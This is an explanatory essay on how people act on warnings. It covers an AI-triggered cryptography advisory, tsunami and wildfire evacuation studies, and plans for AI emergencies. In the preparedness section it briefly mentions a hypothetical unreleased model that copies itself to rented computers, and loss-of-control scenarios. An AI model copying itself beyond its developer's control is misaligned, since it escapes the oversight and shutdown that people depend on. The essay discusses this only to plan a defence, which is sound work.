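None of the official messages named the broken algorithms, so outsiders tried to work them out from the advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) on the day the advisory came out. The agency had told operators to list any systems that used elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, which meant listing systems that used the most common curves, those with 256-bit keys. It still accepted RSA as a stopgap, pointed to AI companies as the source of the news, and mentioned no advance in quantum computers. Valsorda inferred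 that someone had found an attack for ordinary computers, and that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Ryan Hurst was less confident in his reading of the same advisory. He argues in Hurst (2026), *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, that the list would probably have looked the same without any new attack, because the NSA had already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance. This is a fair objection to the main clue. The security expert Bruce Schneier later reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean much less than the everyday one. That supports Valsorda's guess, but it comes from one anonymous source.

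The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had been at a briefing and told people to assume that RSA was also affected, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Anyone who can switch everything soon doesn't need to settle the argument, because, as Hurst points out, the new standards are the right choice either way. But suppose a hospital has one system that uses RSA and another that uses a 256-bit curve, and can replace only one of them this year. If Valsorda is right, it should replace the one that uses the 256-bit curve. Without the name of the algorithm, the hospital has to rely on a blog post or choose at random.

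The episode also shows how hard it is to give useful advice without revealing the secret. The NSA could not have told operators exactly which systems to replace first without also showing attackers where to look. Advice to replace everything at once would have revealed less, but few organisations could have followed it.

### Why not publish the details?

Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can read a warning and use it. Even knowing that a weakness exists helps, because researchers search harder when they know there is something to find. Naming the affected algorithm would narrow the search, and describing the method could make the search unnecessary.

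How much this secrecy hurts defenders depends on what they have to do. A maintainer can't repair a software flaw without knowing where it is, so Anthropic has to send the maintainer those details in private. But the cryptographic weaknesses lie in the mathematics, which nobody can patch. Defenders have to replace the whole cryptographic method, and they can do that without knowing how the attack works, so the companies could withhold the attack's details with little harm to defenders.

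Withholding the algorithm's name is a closer call. The table gives invented figures, in months from the warning.

| | Name withheld | Name published |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders finish switching | 24 | 18 |
| Attackers succeed, if they need the hint | 30 | 12 |
| Attackers succeed, if they are already close | 12 | 12 |

Secrecy keeps everyone safe if attackers need the hint, but it leaves defenders exposed for 12 months if attackers are already close. Publishing leaves defenders exposed for six months in either case. The right choice depends on how far ahead the companies are of everyone else. The fact that they made their discoveries separately suggests their lead may be short, but outsiders can't check this because the companies have also withheld exactly when they made them.

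Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that official silence also left people to rely on scraps of information that may not be accurate. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement and didn't link to it from its home page. As Soghoian understands it, many experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. He fears that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the millennium bug, will take down important systems.

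He would brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. NIST would speak for the government, because much of the security community distrusts the NSA. Trusted experts could at least have told the public which rumours were wrong. But every extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with 100. Officials could limit this risk by telling the experts which algorithms are affected but not how the attack works.

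Governments may also try to control the research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and let the agency see the findings first. That might prevent leaks, but it would stop the researchers who gave this warning from finding the next weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Such controls could also make developers slower to report weaknesses, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear sudden bans would, or lead them to stop looking for them.

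## What makes people act on a warning?

People usually act on a warning once they believe the danger is real, it threatens them and they can do something about it. Most check the warning before they act, which can use up the time they need to escape. A complete message gives them less to check, and practice may let them skip checking. Warnings about AI are harder to act on because few people have practised a response and many have no useful action to take.

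### Five questions before acting

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes what happens between receiving a warning and acting on it, drawing on research into floods, volcanic eruptions, chemical accidents and other dangers. In the model, people first see or hear the danger themselves, notice what others are doing, or receive a warning. They then have to pay attention to this information and understand it. Many people in Saragosa, Texas, missed tornado warnings on an English-language radio station because they listened to Spanish-language stations.

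Someone who understands the warning faces five questions. The table gives invented answers.

| Question | A resident's answer during a tornado warning |
|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Yes, the television shows a tornado on the ground |
| Do I need to protect myself? | Yes, it is heading for my street |
| What could I do? | Go to the basement, or drive away |
| Which option is best? | The basement, because traffic may block the roads |
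| Do I need to do it now? | Yes, it could be here in ten minutes |

If any answer is unclear, people look for more information and may keep looking until it is too late to reach safety. The man in Joplin got stuck at the second question because he knew about a tornado but thought it was to the north of him.

Not everyone works through the whole list. People may leave immediately if someone they trust completely tells them to. Others decide to leave but have no car or safe route. Family members are unlikely to go until they have found each other or agreed where to meet.

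The model is more useful for finding where a response stalled than for predicting who will respond. Lindell and Perry accept that what motivates people to protect themselves is still not entirely clear. Most studies found that people who feel more at risk are more likely to act, but some found no connection. People's opinion of the protective action can matter more than their fear of the danger, so a campaign that only frightens them may achieve little.

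### Milling

Researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend checking a warning with others. People phone relatives, compare television channels, look outside and watch whether the neighbours are packing. This is often sensible, since some warnings are mistakes. According to Lindell and Perry, people who confirm a warning can become more likely to follow it, but confirming it always delays them. People also check for longer when they think they have time to spare, which is risky because nobody can predict exactly when the danger will arrive.

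After the 2011 tsunami, the Japanese government surveyed people at evacuation centres about when they had left. Ishiwatari and Arakida's *Evacuation* reports that 57% left immediately after the earthquake, 31% did something else first, and 11% left only when they could see the wave. The tsunami caught up with 5% of the first group, 7% of the second and about half of the third. These figures understate the danger of delay, because the survey included only survivors.

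Some of the delay came from waiting for other people. Parents went to fetch their children, and residents watched to see what their neighbours would do. Suppose ten neighbours are each willing to leave as soon as one of the others does. If nobody goes first, all ten stay, but one person who leaves without waiting can prompt the other nine to leave.

### Five parts of a useful message

Warning researchers generally recommend that a message give its source, the hazard, the place, the time and an instruction. Here are two invented examples.

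| Part | Tornado | Flaw in a computer program |
|---|---|---|
| Source | National Weather Service | The program's maker and the national cyber agency |
| Hazard | A tornado that can destroy houses | A flaw that lets attackers take over the program |
| Place | The west side of the city | Version 4, on any computer connected to the internet |
| Time | Arriving at about 5:35 pm | Attacks began this morning |
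| Instruction | Go to the basement now | Disconnect the program now, then install version 4.1 |

Together, the parts of a warning answer the model's five questions. The source and the hazard help people decide whether the threat is real. People use the place to judge whether it concerns them and the time to judge how soon to act. With the instruction, they don't have to think of an action themselves. In a warning about a software flaw, the "place" is a version of a program.

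When a warning is vague or leaves something out, people look for the missing information. Lindell and Perry give the example of notices to boil drinking water, which often fail to mention ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables, and rarely suggest alternatives such as bottled water. Experts engaged in a form of milling too when they tried to guess which algorithms the December 2026 cryptography warning had left out.

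A message can also include a probability. In *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) showed 347 people either standard tornado warnings or maps with the probability of a tornado at each location. On average, people who saw the maps thought a tornado was less likely and were less inclined to protect themselves. That is not necessarily a worse result, because the maps made people near the storm feel more threatened and people farther away less so, as a good warning should. The finding therefore may not conflict with the road-salting experiment, where students made better decisions when they saw the probability. Fields measured only what people intended to do.

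### What people did after phone alerts

Phone records can show how people responded to an alert without relying on their memories. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation*, studied 580,000 devices during the wildfires that killed 137 people in Chile's Valparaíso region in February 2024. They counted the phones active on each mast in each 15-minute interval and compared the counts with those from ordinary days.

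The authorities sent the first evacuation alert at 4:45 pm on 2 February. Phone activity was already rising, possibly because people were looking for information and contacting each other. It peaked at an average of about 658 connections per mast, 50% above normal, then fell to 132 within an hour and a half of the alert. Elejalde and colleagues think the alert confirmed a danger many people had already noticed, and was not the only reason they left.

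Phone connections fell 80% from their peak, but this is not the share of people who evacuated. The fall was about 70% from the normal level of about 440 connections. A phone also disappears from the count if its battery runs out or the fire damages the mast. Many people left areas that had received no alert, so some people in the warned areas would probably have left without one.

The first alert on the following day had no visible effect. Elejalde and colleagues suggest that people were tired of alerts, which would be a kind of cry-wolf effect even though the fire was real. But the people in most danger may already have left, so the new alert may have mattered to fewer people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare similar places that received different numbers of alerts.

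People in high-income areas left soonest. Ninety minutes after the first alert, nearly 90% of phone masts in those areas had lost at least three-quarters of their usual connections, compared with 85% in low-income areas and 77% in middle-income areas. Because the poorest areas were not the slowest, money alone doesn't explain who could leave quickly.

Earthquake alerts in Japan give people only seconds to react, and many use that time to brace themselves mentally. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* (Nakayachi, Becker and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 299 people after an alert in and around Gunma in June 2018, and 450 after another alert three weeks later for an earthquake off Chiba. Most people in the first survey stayed still because they were concentrating on preparing themselves for the shaking, not for safety. The second survey had similar results. Neither earthquake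 was destructive, but people had to react before they could know that.

Residents considered the alerts effective because they had time to prepare mentally, and they expected to do the same next time. An agency that only asked people whether the alerts were useful would therefore have missed the problem. Nakayachi later studied whether phone alerts might even discourage people from protecting themselves. According to Doshisha University, current phone alerts do not prompt people to take protective action.

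Someone with ten seconds' notice can't work through five questions, so they need to have decided beforehand to get under a table when an alert comes.

### Simeulue, 2004

People on the Indonesian island of Simeulue had already decided what to do after a strong earthquake. Since 1907, islanders had passed down a rule to run to the hills after about a minute of strong shaking. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006), in *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island*, report that every survivor they interviewed knew this rule, and that waves more than 10 metres high reached the village of Langi less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped.

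After any long earthquake, the islanders grab the children, put anyone who can't walk into a cart and push it up the hill (Cal Poly Humboldt, 2024). The 2004 tsunami demolished Langi, but nobody there died.

*Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026) records the account of a man who had moved from another island and did not trust the rule. He had heard the story from neighbours, not from his own family. When others fled to the hills, he went down to the shore to see whether the story was true, and believed it only when he saw a large, dark wave coming. He survived, but checking took him towards the danger.

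Published death tolls for Simeulue differ. Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues (2008), in *Ethnic groups’ response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami*, give 44 deaths on the island and about 170,000 at the northern tip of Sumatra. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* attributes only seven deaths on Simeulue to the 2004 tsunami. The higher figure may include people killed by an earthquake in March 2005, because officials collected the data after that earthquake. Out of about 83,000 people, seven deaths is one in 12,000, and 44 is one in 1,900.

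Even the higher toll is very low, but the rule was not the only reason. Waves in the more populous south of the island averaged 3 metres, far lower than at Langi. Ishiwatari and Arakida add that islanders had moved their towns to higher ground after the 1907 tsunami. The researchers also couldn't ask the people who died whether they had known the rule. Langi is the most convincing evidence for the rule, because everybody there escaped even though the waves were high and arrived quickly.

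### Kamaishi, 2011

Kamaishi, a Japanese city of about 40,000 people, lost more than 1,000 residents in the 2011 tsunami, which exceeded 15 metres there, according to the Government of Japan (2013). But almost all of its schoolchildren survived. Toshitaka Katada, a professor who had worked with the city's schools for eight years, told the Japanese magazine Wedge (2011) that 2,926 elementary and junior high pupils survived and five died. At the city's overall death rate, at least 70 pupils would have died.

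Katada taught children not to rely on assumptions such as the danger zones on a hazard map, to do the best they could in the circumstances, and to be the first to leave. The third rule addresses the problem of neighbours waiting for each other. At Kamaishi East Junior High School, the earthquake knocked out the intercom, so teachers could not announce an evacuation, but the pupils left anyway. Children from the nearby elementary school, who had always practised with them, followed.

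The training took time to work. Katada had advised the city's schools since 2004, but fewer than 10% of schoolchildren evacuated when an earthquake struck in 2006, according to the Embassy of Japan in Israel's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*. Small emergencies like that one let the city check whether children would follow the lessons.

The 99.8% survival rate overstates how much the training achieved. The Japan Times' *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (2011) reports that the tsunami overwhelmed only three of the city's 14 schools, so pupils at the others may have been safe where they were. The earthquake also struck on a Friday afternoon, when most children were with their teachers. All five children who died were absent from school or had already gone home.

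Being at school did not save most pupils of Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, where 74 of 108 died or went missing. The teachers led the children to the playground, as they had practised, but nobody had chosen where to go in a tsunami. The tsunami caught them on the way to a nearby bridge. Comparing the two cities supports the case for training, but the schools also differed in their surroundings and how staff behaved.

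Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, argue that teaching children to take the initiative works better than frightening them or giving them facts. But Katada had helped design the programme they were judging. The children had also received facts and drills, so we can't tell from their survival in Kamaishi which part of the programme saved them.

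Practising the wrong response can be fatal. About a week before the tsunami, residents of the same part of Kamaishi held a drill at a two-storey community centre, which they chose because elderly people could reach it easily. When the tsunami came, about 200 people went there, and more than 100 of them are thought to have died. Even a good rule can put people in danger. One of the five children who died had learned that older pupils should protect others. She went to help an elderly neighbour, and an aftershock toppled a chest of drawers onto her while she waited.

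### Who can act on an AI warning?

Most people could not see or hear any sign of a dangerous AI system. Lindell and Perry point out that the same is true of radiation and some toxic chemicals. Even after a warning about AI, many people would get stuck at the third question, because they could do nothing useful.

The table gives some actions that different groups could take.

| Group | In hours or days | With months or years to prepare |
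|---|---|---|
| Developers | Restrict a model, tell the makers of vulnerable software | Protect models from theft, build reliable safeguards |
| Governments | Check the warning, coordinate the response | Hire experts, pass emergency laws, stockpile equipment |
| Infrastructure operators | Disconnect exposed systems, install patches | Replace old equipment, practise working without computers |
| Households | Install updates, call back before sending anyone money | Keep backups and a few days' supplies |

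Only developers can restrict an unreleased model. Governments can order others to act, while the operators of hospitals and power grids can limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Households can do the least, and most of their options are precautions worth taking even without a warning, such as turning on automatic updates.

A warning that doesn't tell households what to do may cause harm, because people will look for something to do, such as hoarding food. If households have nothing new to do, the message should tell them so and explain who is dealing with the danger.

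Even organisations that could act may put it off when a warning gives no date. Lindell and Perry describe how people who face a danger without a deadline tend to follow the news passively until the danger is imminent. A hospital could respond the same way to a general warning that AI attacks will get worse. An instruction to install a particular update by Friday is easier to act on, even if the date is only a rough guess.

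Hospitals and power companies could also hold drills. A hospital could treat patients without its computer network for a few hours to check whether staff can find paper records and who has authority to disconnect the system. Kerr County might have learned from a 4 am drill that its dispatcher could not send an alert without a supervisor.

### Deciding the response in advance

Governments and companies can decide much of how they will respond to an AI emergency before it happens, as people on Simeulue did before their tsunami. Researchers and officials have proposed or adopted several ways to do this.

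| Plan | What triggers it | Who acts | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A model shows a stated ability | The developer | Partly, since developers already test for abilities |
| Scenario Response Registry | A threshold that a participant has set for itself | Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators, governments | No, it is a proposal |
| Capability-based planning | No single event, but agreed warning signs prompt a review | Governments | Only in a small paper exercise |
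| China's four-phase framework | An AI incident at one of four levels of severity | AI service providers and the authorities | In disasters and epidemics, but apparently not in an AI emergency |

**If-then commitments.** Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that should trigger strong protective measures, including a delay if necessary. He looked for abilities that could lead to catastrophes costing more than $10 billion and that might appear fairly soon. The six are guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, helping a state build far more damaging ones, strengthening a state's cyber operations, finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating AI research. Claude Mythos arguably had one of these abilities, exploiting software flaws much faster,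 within 16 months of the paper.

Developers then need tests to show whether a model has such an ability. Karnofsky suggests first designing the hardest practical test, which he calls a limit eval. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so developers would normally use easier tests that any model capable of passing the hard one should also pass. A model that fails an easier test is probably safe in that respect, so only models that pass need a harder one.

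By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that these policies now set thresholds for dangerous abilities, name who makes the decisions, and promise to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they mainly cover what happens inside each company, not how hospitals or governments should respond if the safeguards fail.

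The California law that sets deadlines for reporting incidents also requires large developers to publish a policy for catastrophic risks and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is now routine, unlike carrying out the promised response. Even the testing can leave uncertainty, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold showed. Anthropic did withhold Mythos, but that doesn't show that a developer will keep a promise made years earlier when it would rather break it.

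Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a public register of plans for AI emergencies. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each participant would file what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. For example, a hospital might plan to move its records to a cloud company during a cyberattack, while the cloud company plans to stop accepting new customers. Each plan makes sense on its own, but together they would leave the hospital with nowhere to move its records.

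The register would also let participants see that others intended to act. Mengesha cites experiments with games about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Players who didn't know exactly how much was needed contributed much less, even though they wanted to succeed, because they no longer expected the others to contribute enough. An AI developer that doubts its rivals will respond to a danger has the same reason to hold back. But these games simplify the problem, and nobody has yet shown that a register would solve it.

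In capability-based planning, officials ask what they would need to be able to do in many different AI emergencies, rather than guess which one is most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which Mengesha co-wrote, gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

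The researchers chose scenarios involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. They listed 65 critical actions a government might need to take, but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the most scenarios. When they counted only actions that would decide the outcome, containing a model already in use came first, at 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

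In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 actions were necessary. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so a government could be fairly good at every action and still usually fail. The ratings are the researchers' own, and they call the numbers illustrative, so the exercise shows how the method works but not which actions a government should fund first.

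China treats AI incidents as part of its general system for emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists them alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that cover ten types of incident. Under the guidelines, service providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor their systems continuously, respond quickly to incidents and review how they responded.

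An advantage of this approach is that officials have already had some practice with the procedure in other disasters. But responding to an earthquake doesn't test whether they can recognise or contain a dangerous AI model. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still focus mainly on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to adopt if-then commitments, which would specify abilities to test for and thresholds to watch in the first two phases.

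### Would companies keep their promises?

A developer has the most reason to break a promise when keeping it would let a rival get ahead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that, without outside checks and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. Some promises make an exception for this. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed letting developers lower their required safeguards if another company crosses the same threshold without those safeguards.

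Such an exception lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, although it is reasonable to argue for one because restraint by one company alone may prevent little harm. Suppose three companies promise to withhold any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and one of them breaks its promise. If the other two then release theirs, criminals can try three models instead of one, and regulators have to get three companies to withdraw a model.

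Supporters of public plans reply that other people can at least see when a company abandons one. A government that had relied on the plan could start preparing for the model's release, and customers or staff could object. In California, the company might also be breaking the law. It could rewrite its plan first, but anyone could compare the old version with the new one.

This reply works best for promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but whether the model had crossed a threshold beforehand may be clear only from confidential tests. A company could therefore nominally keep to its published policy by interpreting the results generously. Outside evaluators with access to the tests could make that harder. Mengesha's register might not help the public check, because the authority might share the scenarios widely but show the plans only to participants.

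A developer may also decide that it would lose less by being seen to break a promise than by keeping it. Mengesha suggests that participants could put up a bond, a sum of money they would lose if they failed to act as they had promised. If delaying a model would cost a developer $1 billion, a $50 million bond would be only 5% of that, and the developer might choose to lose the bond. A bond of more than $1 billion would make delay the less expensive choice, but only if someone other than the developer decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.
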